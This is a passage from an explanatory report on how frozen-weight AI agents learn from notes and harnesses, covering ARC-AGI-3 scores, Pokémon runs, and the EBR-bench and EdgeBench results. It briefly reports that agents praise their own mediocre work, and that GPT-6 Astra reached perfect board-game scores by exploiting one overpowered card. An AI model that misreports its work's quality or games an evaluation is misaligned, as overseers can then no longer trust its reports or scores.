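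The models may have become better at learning new games in general, or only at learning games like these. Hidden games prevent a model from memorising solutions, but a developer can still train it on large numbers of similar games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that something similar happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks. As evidence, it cites a Gemini 3 model that used the correct ARC colour codes in its reasoning although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the ARC Prize team attributes Opus 5's jump to stronger logical reasoning, but also that the model gained less on a private set of puzzle games based on *The Witness*.

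ARC Prize compares scores on public and hidden games to look for signs of overfitting, but it has been inconsistent about which games are harder. It describes the public games as easier in its paper and June thread, which fits Opus 4.8's higher score on them, 4.9%. In its current testing policy, it describes them as harder. The score gap therefore doesn't help much in judging how much of the progress is specific to this kind of game.

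### How models misread the games

Before the summer, models mostly failed at understanding rather than remembering. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published on 1 May, covers 160 replays. Coding agents compared each run with a written strategy for the game, and a person checked the findings. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the normal test, so ARC Prize analysed separate runs in which it prompted the model to explain itself.

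Most often, a model identified what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, the player must reproduce a target picture by turning a bucket and dipping it in paint. By step 4, Opus 4.7 had identified which button turned the bucket, and by step 6 it had observed another button apply the paint. It never combined the two into a plan and scored 0%. OpenAI later showed GPT-5.6 Sol solving all six levels of this game with retained reasoning and compaction.

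Models also mistook the games for ones they knew from training. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, which is about key combinations, as a version of Breakout and scored 0%. In other runs, models took the game for Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban because something on the screen looked similar, then wasted actions testing rules that didn't apply. Knowledge from training helped the models in Pokémon Red but often misled them in these games.

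A model could clear a level without learning anything from it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported the active character, an error that didn't matter on that level. The second level required matching shapes and pushing things, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. It scored 2.04% for the game.

Better memory would not have fixed these runs. Opus would have failed in the same way even if it had written its teleporting theory into a note and reread it every turn. Opus tended to settle on a theory quickly and act on it even when it was false, whereas GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but kept adding others without committing to any.

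Opus 4.8 understood some games sooner than Opus 4.7. On dc22, it worked out that switches connected parts of a maze, and it cleared three levels. Opus 4.7 had not identified which object it controlled after 295 actions and 17 resets. But Opus 4.8 then got into a loop on the harder fourth level, where it spent about 490 actions going through five theories that contradicted one another and repeating identical clicks.

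These interpretations of replays are less precise than the scores. In May, ARC Prize wrote that Opus 4.7 correctly identified the mirrored movement in the game ar25 at step 4. In June, ARC Prize wrote that the same model cleared that level by brute force in 136 actions and never stated the rule. The two accounts may describe different runs, but they differ on what the model understood.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

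ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* does not revisit the three failures, so the evidence that they are gone must come from Astra's replays and scores. The published examples of its notes use a compact shorthand to record where objects are, what each control does and which moves to make next. In these examples, Astra turned the effects it saw into rules it could plan with and described each game in the game's own terms instead of borrowing from Breakout or Tetris.

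The adapter scores are better evidence that Astra learned from the levels it won than the notes, which don't prove it on their own. Astra completed almost everything in that harness, including the late levels, which combine earlier mechanics. It could hardly have done so if it had learned false rules from the tutorials. None of the three failures can have been common in those runs.

That conclusion does not extend to the Standard harness, where Astra missed more than a third of the available points. The foundation has not published a breakdown of the missing points. Astra may have misunderstood some games, or understood them and later lost information it had not written down.

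Astra also learned efficiently. With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, the foundation expected people to remain more efficient even if AI eventually solved the games, because it thought AI would need to explore more. It now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a frontier model that understands a game's mechanics generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

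The comparison favours Astra in some respects. People received $5 for each game they finished in a 90-minute session and nothing for saving moves, so they had a reason to try things quickly instead of thinking at length before each action. Astra's thinking was expensive but did not count towards its score. Astra needed less experience of each game than people did, but its run cost $17,332, or about $315 per game, compared with roughly $13 per game for a participant before bonuses.

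In a different harness that let it run code, Astra also stored what it learned as programs. While playing tu93, a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find its way around. It then added combat rules, followed by a model of the moving patrols and a script that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. Its weights stayed frozen throughout. The agent can test a note written as a program, which gives it a chance to catch its own mistakes. The human players had no such tools, and these runs show what the model can do together with its software.

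### A Pokémon game without a walkthrough

In larger games, an agent has much more to remember between screens. Hu gave Fable 5 a Chinese translation, released in January 2026, of Team Rocket Edition, a Pokémon fan game in which the player is a recruit in the villains' organisation. The game is almost certainly absent from the model's training data. Hu used the same harness as in the earlier FireRed test.

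| After 2,000 turns | FireRed | Team Rocket Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | First badge, on to Route 3 | Middle of the first mission |
| Equivalent human play | 2.5–3 hours | 40–60 minutes |
| Times the model wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Repeated conversations | 6 | 34 |
| Tokens written | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| Updates to notes | 68 | 66 |

The model did learn during the run. It worked out that it could surf on light blue water but not on dark blue. After losing to another recruit, it wrote a plan for a rematch, trained its team and won.

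But it was very bad at keeping track of places. At turn 456, it stood in front of a building that it said looked like a Pokémon Center, but walked on because it was looking for a warehouse. At turn 1,570, a character gave it a task at the Pokémon Center on that island. It wrote the task down correctly, then went back to the base where it had started. Almost 400 turns later, it was still guessing in its notes where the building might be.

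This resembles the example of the iron door whose key the cook holds. When the model saw the building, it had no particular reason to think the location would matter, and by the time the location mattered, the screenshot was long gone. A person would probably have remembered roughly where the building was without trying to. The episode fits the structural view well, but it doesn't rule out the capability view, since a more careful model might have recorded every landmark in a new town. Fable 5 had begun to draw a map in its notes, in its own notation. Hu thinks the main difficulty is turning pictures into a spatial map, and wonders whether text can represent such a map at all.

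Hu does not attribute the whole difference to the missing walkthroughs. The fan game starts in a warehouse maze that is much harder than the opening of FireRed, and there was only one session of each game. The number of times a model writes "blocked" is also a rough measure of how often it was blocked. Hu has proposed a cleaner test that would keep the look of FireRed but secretly rearrange its map.

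Fable 5 also came out before the large jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores, and it has no score on the foundation's list. Nobody appears to have run Astra or Fable 5.2 on the fan game. The poor result may therefore be due more to the limits of a June 2026 model than to the limits of notes.

### How much the small games leave out

ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model with frozen weights can learn the rules of a game it has never seen and use them a few minutes later. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games are deterministic, with closed-ended mechanics and goals, and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so one careful observation can establish a rule. Clearing a level confirms that the player did something right, and the player can undo a move or restart a level after a mistake.

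The games do put some pressure on memory. One frame contains 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, about 40 frames would reach the official harness's 175,000-character limit. A replay can exceed 700 frames, so the model has to write down at least some of what it learns.

Still, these ARC-AGI-3 runs last hundreds of actions, while Claude's Pokémon Red runs lasted tens or hundreds of thousands of steps over weeks or months. A wrong note in ARC-AGI-3 can do damage only until the game ends, whereas Opus 4.5 spent months acting on wrong notes about the switches in Pokémon's Cinnabar Mansion.

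## What is lost when only written notes carry over?

ARC Prize's two harnesses are in effect an experiment on notes, because the same model, with the same frozen weights, plays the same games in both, and the harnesses differ in how much of its own past it can still read. In the Standard harness, the model can read its visible notes and a truncated record of the game. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its private reasoning, and compaction replaces truncation.

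### One move in each harness

Suppose a model is on its 30th move. In its private reasoning, it has just worked out that a block has to reach a certain corner, and that five more moves will get it there.

In the Standard harness, the model replies with its next action and any notes it chooses to add. The harness saves the reply and the new screen but discards the private reasoning. On move 31, the model reads the earlier screens, its earlier actions and its notes. If it didn't write the plan down, it has to work out a plan again and may choose a different one. Once the history reaches its limit, the oldest messages drop out, and any notes in them are lost unless the model has repeated them since.

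In the Provider Adapter harness, the model still has its reasoning from move 30 when it reaches move 31, so it can make the next of the five moves. When the conversation grows too long, a summary replaces the older part, and the model loses some detail about the early game. The experiment therefore compares brief notes with a much fuller but still incomplete record, made up of recent reasoning and a summary.

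### GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games

OpenAI ran the comparison on the 25 public games in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol's low official score had puzzled its staff. Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

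Sol's better-known score of 7.8% comes from the hidden games, so it can't be compared with its 38.3% on the public games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* makes that comparison. It also compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2% on the hidden games, which doesn't show which model is better.

The drop in output tokens helps explain the higher score. With its reasoning retained, Sol thought less before each move and followed more coherent strategies. OpenAI reports that retained reasoning helped and compaction then helped further, but it gives no separate scores, so we don't know how much each contributed to the 25 points.

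Some of the gap may come from training. OpenAI trains its models to think privately before they reply, and it keeps that thinking in the conversation history during training. A model trained this way had little need to copy its plans into its visible replies. ARC Prize had already noticed that GPT models tended to reply with only an action. If Sol lost its plans mainly because it never learned to write them down, different training could fix much of the problem without changing the harness.

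*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness called Schema, in which the model writes the rules of each game as a program, tests the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. With Schema, Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, again with unchanged weights. If a game scored below 80, Schema reran it at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result, which raised the score somewhat. Schema also gave the model a method for working out the rules, so the gain over 38.3% doesn't come only from remembering more.

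### GPT-6 Astra at six levels of effort

ARC Prize repeated the comparison with GPT-6 Astra on the hidden games. It ran both harnesses at each reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
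| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Effort hardly matters with the adapter but matters a great deal in the Standard harness, probably because a model that has lost its earlier thinking has to redo it on every move, and low effort doesn't allow enough thinking for that.

The bottom row is odd because, in the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no private reasoning as with a little. One possible explanation is that with private reasoning switched off, a model reasons in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while at low effort it reasons privately and the harness discards that reasoning. But if the model produces no private reasoning when it is switched off, the adapter has none to retain, and the remaining 61.5-point gap between the harnesses must come from compaction or some other difference. ARC Prize doesn't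 comment on this row, and every figure in the table comes from a single run.

The Standard runs were also more expensive at every level of effort. At medium effort, the Standard run cost $48,090 and the adapter run $19,285. ARC Prize counted 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, and on those the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. So even when the model wins, losing its earlier reasoning makes it use more tokens, because it has to repeat that reasoning.

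### Why the gaps don't form a trend

The difference between Sol's gap of 25 points and Astra's gap of 35.9 points at max effort does not show that newer models depend more on what the Standard harness discards. The two gaps come from different sets of games and, more importantly, no score can exceed 100%, which limits how large each gap can be.

Whether the richer harness helped Astra more than Sol depends on the measure. Astra gained more percentage points, but its score rose by a factor of 1.6, compared with 2.9 for Sol. Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness, so it could gain up to 86.7 points, and it gained 29% of them with the richer harness. Astra started at 62.7%, so it could gain at most 37.3 points, and it gained 96% of them. Because Astra's score with the richer harness was close to the maximum, the gap between its two scores could be much larger or somewhat smaller on harder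 games.

The same problem affects newer models. Faisal's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra show a gap of 29.7 points between the adapter and Standard scores. The adapter score was already at the ceiling, so the gap narrowed only because the Standard score rose.

The Standard scores are more informative on their own, since none is near the ceiling. With the adapter, the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI score within 2.5 points of one another, but in the Standard harness they range from 49.8% (Gemini 4 Argon) to 81.2% (Fable 5.2). All three can evidently work out the games when they keep their reasoning, so most of the points they lose in the Standard harness must come from losing it. Fable 5.2 loses far fewer points than the others, which suggests that a model can learn to put most of what it needs into visible notes. No published analysis of its notes shows how it does this.

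### How far the result reaches

Both conditions used the same weights, so the gap measures how much the agent loses when the Standard harness discards information, including what it loses by having to work things out again. The structural view predicts this gap, but it also predicts that the richer harness will fail once a run is long enough. The games are too short to test that second prediction.

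OpenAI set its window at 175,000 tokens, and each grid cell takes about one token. By a rough calculation, the window would fill after about 43 frames, so a game of 700 frames would need compaction about 16 times. Hu's Pokémon harness replaces the history every 20 turns, which would happen 1,000 times or more over the tens of thousands of turns that Hu expects a full game to take. A detail with a small chance of being dropped from each summary will usually survive 16 summaries but may well be lost over 1,000.

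In *GPT-6 Astra*, its September launch page, OpenAI acknowledges that a summary may omit details such as why an attempted repair failed. The page introduces an experimental Codex option that lets Astra keep notes across context windows instead of repeatedly compressing everything into a single summary. The earlier windows remain searchable, so the original text is still available if the notes leave something out. OpenAI was thus adding notes back for long coding sessions five weeks after it had recommended compaction for ARC-AGI-3.

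### Which harness is the fair test?

ARC Prize chose a bare harness because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the engineers who build software around it. A harness can contain so much of the solution that the score is weak evidence of the model's ability. The Decoder reports that in tests with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a hand-made harness on a game known in advance, and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

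OpenAI replies that a bare harness is not neutral either, because someone has to decide what happens to the reasoning and what to do when the context window fills, and those decisions affect the score. It recommends testing models with the settings that customers use in ChatGPT and Codex, and points out that the changes do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. This argument serves OpenAI's commercial interests, but it is hard to dismiss because few users would choose to have an agent's reasoning deleted after each step.

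François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted much of this. According to The Decoder, Chollet rules out harnesses made to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allows general settings that every API customer can use. Chollet said that using different settings for different developers creates "a potential parity issue" but is acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported. The Decoder reads this as a concession that the original test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. It remained unclear whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had.

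ARC Prize has since decided to report both scores. It still thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, where it has all the information it needs and must decide what to preserve. Notes in the Standard harness are also easier to study because anyone can read them. ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the adapter carries forward, so it can't tell whether a success came from a retained plan or a good summary.

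The Next Web objects that the 99.9% belongs to an assembled system, while the product on sale is a model. That is a fair complaint about advertising, but someone deciding whether to use an agent would be relying on the whole system. The Standard score is the better guide to how a model performs when it has only notes, and the adapter score is the better guide to what the same model can do when the software keeps more.

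### From transcripts to tactics

If notes are often the bottleneck, it matters whether newer models write better ones. The most direct comparison is in Anthropic's post on harness design, which compares two models' notes after 14,000 steps of playing Pokémon.

Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files and was still in the second town. It recorded what characters told it, whether or not it mattered. Two files were near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon. In one, it wrote that Caterpie and Weedle are both caterpillars, that only Weedle is poisonous, and that this information is "crucial for future encounters and battles". Notes like these make the important ones hard to find.

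Opus 4.6 had earned three badges and had 10 files, sorted into directories. It kept one file for lessons from its failures. There it wrote that a Bellsprout will put the player's Pokémon to sleep and then trap it, so it is best to knock the Bellsprout out first with a particular move. It also wrote that the floor-arrow mazes lead to different places depending on where the player enters, so every entrance is worth trying. It recorded that a certain wall is solid along its whole length, and included the step at which it confirmed this.

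Opus 4.6's notes are much more useful because they describe a situation and what to do in it, whereas Zhao and colleagues judged many agents' lessons too vague to act on. The entry about the wall also records that the model has already checked, which can prevent a loop.

The comparison is limited because Anthropic selected the excerpts and doesn't state whether the two models had the same harness. Better notes may also be as much a result of better play as a cause of it, since a model stuck in the second town can't write about floor-arrow mazes it hasn't reached. Tidy notes can still be missing information. One viewer remembers Opus 4.6 deleting its own description of a switch while tidying up.

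Results on web research suggest that the form of the record matters as well. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 did no better on BrowseComp when given more room for compaction. But on BrowseComp-Plus, a related test, its accuracy rose from 60.4% to 67.2% when it had a folder where it could save files and read them later. A model that is poor at summarising its whole history may still be able to pick out single facts worth saving.

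### Astra's shorthand

GPT-6 Astra's notes look more like code than prose. In s5i5, a game about mechanisms that extend, retract and rotate, it recorded the state of a level as "L8: hub q2 (8↓)" followed by a list of lengths, where L8 is the level and q2 is the hub's rotation. It wrote a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", meaning three changes to two coloured mechanisms in a fixed order. It also listed the coordinates of each operation's control so that it wouldn't have to find them again. In another game, wa30, it used a single line to record the turn number, the player's position, what the player was carrying and which way the player was facing.

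ARC Prize has seen other models do similar things, but considers Astra's notes unusually precise and dense. The notation suits a harness that discards the reasoning behind each move, because it records the unfinished plan as well as the facts. A model that reads the line about the three mechanisms can continue the plan without working out why it chose that order.

It also suits these games. The model receives the screen as a grid of numbers, so every object has exact coordinates, and the rules never change. Describing a town in a Pokémon game this way would be much harder for a model that sees only screenshots. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, welcomes the symbolic notes but considers their robustness the key open question. Even in games well suited to such notes, Astra relied on them for a Standard score of only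 62.7%. This suggests that its notes often weren't good enough, despite the good examples.

### Fable 5's operations manual

Notes can also improve without a new model. In the FireRed run, Hu prompted Fable 5 to record its location, objective, team and main lessons. In August 2026, Hu removed that list for a run of Pokémon Sapphire. Hu only warned the model that it would forget anything it left out of its notes, and asked it to stay within about 1,000 tokens.

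Hu reports in *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* that Fable 5 updated its notes about as often as before, 61 times against 68, but the average version grew from 858 to 1,155 characters. The old notes had described the current situation, while the new ones were closer to an operations manual. Fable 5 added battle plans for named opponents, the position of each attack in the menu, a rough map of the town and a list of finished errands. It also wrote rules for itself, including one that the way is blocked if the screenshot looks the same after a few presses.

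It won the first badge at about turn 1,110, compared with turn 1,785 in FireRed, and was about to fight for the second when the run ended. Hu credits the richer notes and longer sequences of button presses. But Hu had also removed advice to keep those sequences short, so the run can't separate the effect of the notes from that of the longer sequences. The comparison also covers only one session each of two different games. The result still suggests that a prompt written to help a model take notes can hold it back, because whoever writes the list has to guess what will matter.

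But much of the manual came from Fable 5's training rather than from playing the game. It already knew the plot, so before it entered a forest it had written down whom it expected to meet there. A model that knows what is coming also knows what to record, which may be why Fable 5's notes worked so much better here than in Team Rocket Edition, where it had no such knowledge to draw on.

The notes also had the wrong game from beginning to end. Fable 5 was playing Pokémon Sapphire but recorded that it was playing Ruby, the companion version, and never checked. The mistake did little harm because the games are almost identical and the model hedged where they differ, writing "Team Aqua/Magma" for the villains. But it shows that an early guess can survive 61 rewrites if nothing forces the agent to question it. Hu had added a warning to the FireRed prompt that notes are past guesses and not facts,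 after the small model's false note about movement ruined a run.

### What Anthropic took out, and what it left in

Hu's list is one example of a harness part that was no longer needed. Anthropic argues more generally that each part of a harness encodes an assumption about what the model can't do, and that these assumptions become outdated. Its work on agents that build whole applications shows which assumptions no longer held.

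Anthropic first dropped the context resets, which Opus 4.5 no longer needed. The harness for Opus 4.5 still divided the work into sprints of one feature each. Before each sprint, a coding agent and a testing agent agreed on what would count as finished, and the tester graded the result afterwards. Building a program for making retro games this way cost over 20 times as much as having one agent work alone. The full harness's version could be played, but in the lone agent's version the characters didn't respond to the controls.

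Anthropic removed the sprints for Opus 4.6, so the harness no longer split the job into pieces. It now tested the work only at the end. In Anthropic's test, the model built a music production program in about four hours at a cost of $124, and the coding agent worked coherently for more than two hours.

The planner and the tester stayed. Without the planner, which turned a short request into a full specification, the coding agent built something less ambitious. The tester was still useful for work near the limit of the model's ability. In the music program, it found that the user couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button did nothing but switch on and off. Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own work even when it is mediocre, and that it is easier to prompt a separate tester to be sceptical than to make the agent criticise itself.

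The parts that helped a model stay coherent over a long job became unnecessary first, and those that made up for poor judgement lasted longer. This supports the capability view on coherence, though the evidence is one engineer's account of a few builds, not repeated trials. The engineer removed the parts one at a time because an earlier attempt to remove many at once had failed to match the original results.

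None of these removals eliminated written memory, and the longer sessions still used compaction. Anthropic's later *Scaling Managed Agents* argues that summarizing and trimming involve irreversible decisions, when it is hard to know what later steps will need. The service it describes also keeps a permanent log, outside the context window, of everything that happened. The agent can request any part of it, for example to reread the events just before something went wrong.

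The same idea has also worked for others on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won ARC Prize's 2026 paper award for giving a model its complete history and letting it search the record with code. Strands Agents, a maker of agent software, cites research on PRO-LONG, a harness that keeps the history in an external log and retrieves only the relevant parts. PRO-LONG scored about the same as two specialised harnesses, one of them Schema, while using 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens.

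A searchable log would help the agent in the castle that never wrote down who had the key to the iron door. The message would still be there at step 900 if the agent thought to look for it. The log would help less if the agent had misread the message and believed that the door could never open, because then it would have no reason to search.

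## Do agents improve over repeated attempts by reading their own notes?

Notes that help an agent during one run could also help it do better on the next. In this setting, the agent completes an attempt, then starts again from the beginning with its notes on what happened last time. Its weights are frozen, so any reliable improvement must come from the text it kept. This is a harder test of the notes than ARC-AGI-3, where a model has to learn a game only well enough to finish it once.

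### A high score is not a rising score

A model's level is how well it scores. Its gain is how much better it scores on late attempts than on early ones, and only the gain shows learning. Suppose three models each play a game ten times, and the maximum score is 21 (the numbers are invented):

| Model | Average, attempts 1–2 | Average, attempts 9–10 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 4 | 4 | 0 |
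| Newer | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Learner | 3 | 7 | 4 |

The newer model beats the older one on every attempt because its training gave it better skills, but it learns nothing from one attempt to the next. The agent that does learn finishes below the newer model, even though it is the only one that improves with practice. A leaderboard of final scores would not show that improvement.

Gains can also be misleading. A model that starts near the maximum score has little room to improve. And the best of ten attempts will usually beat the first by luck, even if the agent forgets everything between attempts.

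### Ten games of Earthborne Rangers

The most direct test is a benchmark described in *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, from the research group Epoch AI. Models repeatedly play a board game about exploring a wilderness. The game is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised it, and it consists almost entirely of cards and text, so poor vision is not the main obstacle.

A playthrough covers the first five days of the game's campaign and takes an experienced person two to four hours. The agent has to discover the 21 objectives for itself. It plays ten times, and is told in its prompt that the first eight playthroughs are for exploring and learning and only the last two count. The model's score is the better of those two.

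The agent can look up cards, read the rulebook and keep a folder of notes. Compaction occurs whenever the history reaches 250,000 tokens, several times in each playthrough. Epoch AI encourages agents to take notes because they have no other way to keep specific information across compactions.

To measure the gain, Epoch AI compares a long run with a separate run in which the same model gets only two playthroughs and is told to score as high as possible immediately. The learning score is the better of the last two games in the long run minus the better of the two games in the short run. Both figures are the best of two, so luck helps them about equally. Subtracting the long run's first scores from its last could make the gain look too large, because an agent that knows its early games don't count may spend them on experiments.

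### No gain in July 2026

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the benchmark's first results on 1 July. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 played up to 30 times each, and their scores stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 objectives that an experienced human player had reached. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only because they started higher. So a year of progress had produced the invented table's newer model rather than its learner.

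Most of the lost points came from poor tactics. Damage in this game is called fatigue. It removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets around 15 rounds a day, while a random player takes 3.5 and gets about five. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1 and got fewer than eight rounds, because they often chased objectives without first dealing with the creatures causing the fatigue. They kept making this mistake through dozens of games, although the damage it caused was visible every day.

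The models also explored very little. Before each playthrough, the player builds a deck of 24 cards, and the strongest deck may be able to score twice as much as the weakest. Counting only the main choices (four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles), there are 32 types of deck. A sensible player with eight practice games would try several. Each model used one type in at least half of its practice games, and one model used the same type in all of them. If anything, newer models explored less, since GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8.

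Better memory alone could not have fixed this, because an agent that always plays the same deck learns nothing about the others to write down. This habit is a mild form of looping, since the agent repeats a plan that works poorly but has not failed outright.

Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide containing all the advice one experienced player could think of. This removes several ways an agent can lose a fact, because an expert has already noticed what matters and written it down correctly. The models completed between 2 and 3.5 more objectives, but still did far worse than the expert. So poor note-taking was not the only barrier in these tests, and the models also struggled to play well when they had good notes.

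That conclusion depends partly on the kind of guide. Epoch AI later replaced its guide with one that recommends a specific deck and lists the steps to take in the game, and scores rose more than they had with the earlier guide. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding about lessons too vague to act on. A model can follow instructions more easily than it can apply advice, but an agent writing its own notes has to work out those instructions first, and in July none of the models had done so.

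### What had changed by October

When the independent auditor Generality Labs reviewed the benchmark at the end of July, learning scores were either indistinguishable from zero or negative, meaning that some models did no better after practice and others did worse. This no longer holds for the newest models. In October, Epoch AI reported that in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, while other frontier models gained between two and three.

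A gain of five objectives is nearly a quarter of the maximum score. Its exact size is uncertain because it is the best result from one setting, and since September the standard experiments have used five runs per model instead of ten. It is clearer that agents do improve, because several models did and Epoch AI also saw more capable models write better notes.

GPT-6 Astra's result is harder to interpret. The model got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to the summary of the October update on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. The card let it avoid much of the fatigue and travel that normally make the game difficult. Earlier models had used the same card, but none had worked out how strong it was.

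Epoch AI has since banned the card because it wants to measure more than whether a model can find one trick. But discovering such a card is a good use of eight practice games, and the best human participant did the same. The perfect scores alone don't show whether Astra discovered it through practice. A model that understood the card on first reading would also score 21 and have a learning score of zero.

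The public leaderboard has the same limitation. It ranks models by their best score in the last two games, which doesn't show how much they improved, and Epoch AI stopped publishing its charts of learning in September. Epoch says frontier models since Astra score above the median human participant on average and sometimes match the best. That is a large change from July, when Epoch offered its 15 human recruits a bonus for reaching just 10 objectives, a result it labelled "better than AI". Some of the change comes from learning and some from a better start, but the leaderboard doesn't show how much comes from each.

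Agents also seem to stop improving early. For two months, Epoch AI ran tests of 18 playthroughs alongside its tests of 10, then dropped the longer ones because the extra games had little effect. This fits the structural view, in which agents write down the easy lessons early and improve little afterwards. But most of the models in those tests were learning almost nothing anyway, and nobody has published a longer test of a model that improves by five objectives over ten games.

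### How much the set-up holds agents back

The auditors found that agents filled their notes with anecdotes instead of strategy and left contradictions in them. They suggested forcing agents to reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before each compaction, and timing compactions for the end of a game. Epoch AI declined these suggestions because keeping one's own notes in order and coping with compaction are part of what it wants to measure. It accepts that a different design could probably help the models learn more.

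Other settings affect scores about as much as practice does. Epoch AI compared compaction at 250,000 tokens with compaction near the limit of each model's context window. With compaction at 250,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher and Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Each difference equals more than two objectives, roughly what most frontier models now gain from eight practice games.

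In September, Epoch AI also added an optional harness in which a lead agent can delegate games to up to four subagents. It had seen models repeat the same strategies and hoped that several agents would explore more of the game than one.

### A curve for learning from feedback

Six days after the first EBR-bench results, Seed, the AI research group of the Chinese company ByteDance, published a paper that seems to reach the opposite conclusion. *EdgeBench* (2026) follows agents through 134 long tasks and finds that they improve steadily and predictably for as long as they work, and that newer models learn much faster than older ones.

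The tasks include 39 in science and machine learning, 36 in software, 19 in optimisation, 19 in professional work such as finance and law, 13 in formal mathematics and 8 games. Human experts would need an estimated 57 hours per task on average. An agent works in its own folder, where it can run unlimited tests. It can also submit its work to a separate judge, which scores it on hidden cases and returns feedback. Five models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each made three 12-hour attempts at every task.

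For each model, the researchers averaged the best score so far across all the tasks and fitted this formula:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here t is the time spent working and S(t) is the average best score at that time. S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, t_mid is the time when it reaches half the ceiling, and β sets how steeply it rises. With a ceiling of 60, a midpoint of two hours and a β of 1, the score is 20 after one hour, 30 after two, 40 after four, 48 after eight and just over 53 after sixteen. Eventually, each doubling of the time adds less than the one before. Plotted against the logarithm of time, the curve is a symmetrical S, hence the name log-sigmoid.

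The real results flatten in the same way. Opus 4.8 scored 39.0 after two hours, 45.7 after four, and 51.3 after twelve. The final two hours added only 0.4 points.

*EdgeBench* proposes an explanation for the shape. It treats a task as a network of small achievements, each of which makes its neighbours easier to reach. For example, a working data pipeline makes it possible to see which part of an analysis is wrong. If x is the fraction of the ceiling reached so far, the rate of progress per unit of log time is βx(1 − x). Progress is slow at the start, when there are few achievements to build on, fastest halfway to the ceiling, and slow again at the end, when few achievements remain. Solving this equation gives the formula above.

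The fit is very close (an average R² of 0.998, where 1 would be perfect). This is partly because a best-so-far score can never fall, and averaging over 134 tasks smooths out the plateaus and jumps of individual runs. Three other S-shaped curves fit nearly as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points against 0.39, so the data don't single out the proposed explanation. The forecasts are better evidence, because a curve fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted the rest of the 12-hour run to within about one point for every model.

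The researchers extended some runs to 28 hours (80 tasks, four models) and some to 72 hours (18 tasks, two models). The same form of curve fitted the results at both lengths. The 72-hour runs are among the longest controlled tests of agents with frozen weights, but averages over so few tasks reveal little about individual runs that go wrong.

To compare model generations, *EdgeBench* used 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts were similarly poor, scoring about 7 out of 100. It defines learning speed as the number of points a model gains in the first two hours. Learning speed grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and across the leading models it doubled roughly every three months. That rate can't continue for long because scores are capped at 100. More frequent submission doesn't fully explain the growth, since a larger share of later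 models' submissions improved their scores.

### Why the two results don't conflict

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over 30 games of Earthborne Rangers, but they improved for 12 hours on EdgeBench. Both studies tested these models, so the difference must come from what the tests measure.

EdgeBench and Earthborne Rangers differ mainly in what the agent keeps. In EdgeBench, it keeps its unfinished work. A program that passes 60 tests after three hours still passes them after four, even if the agent has forgotten how it wrote the code. Steady progress there doesn't necessarily mean the agent is getting better at the task. In Earthborne Rangers, each playthrough starts from nothing, and only what the agent knows can help.

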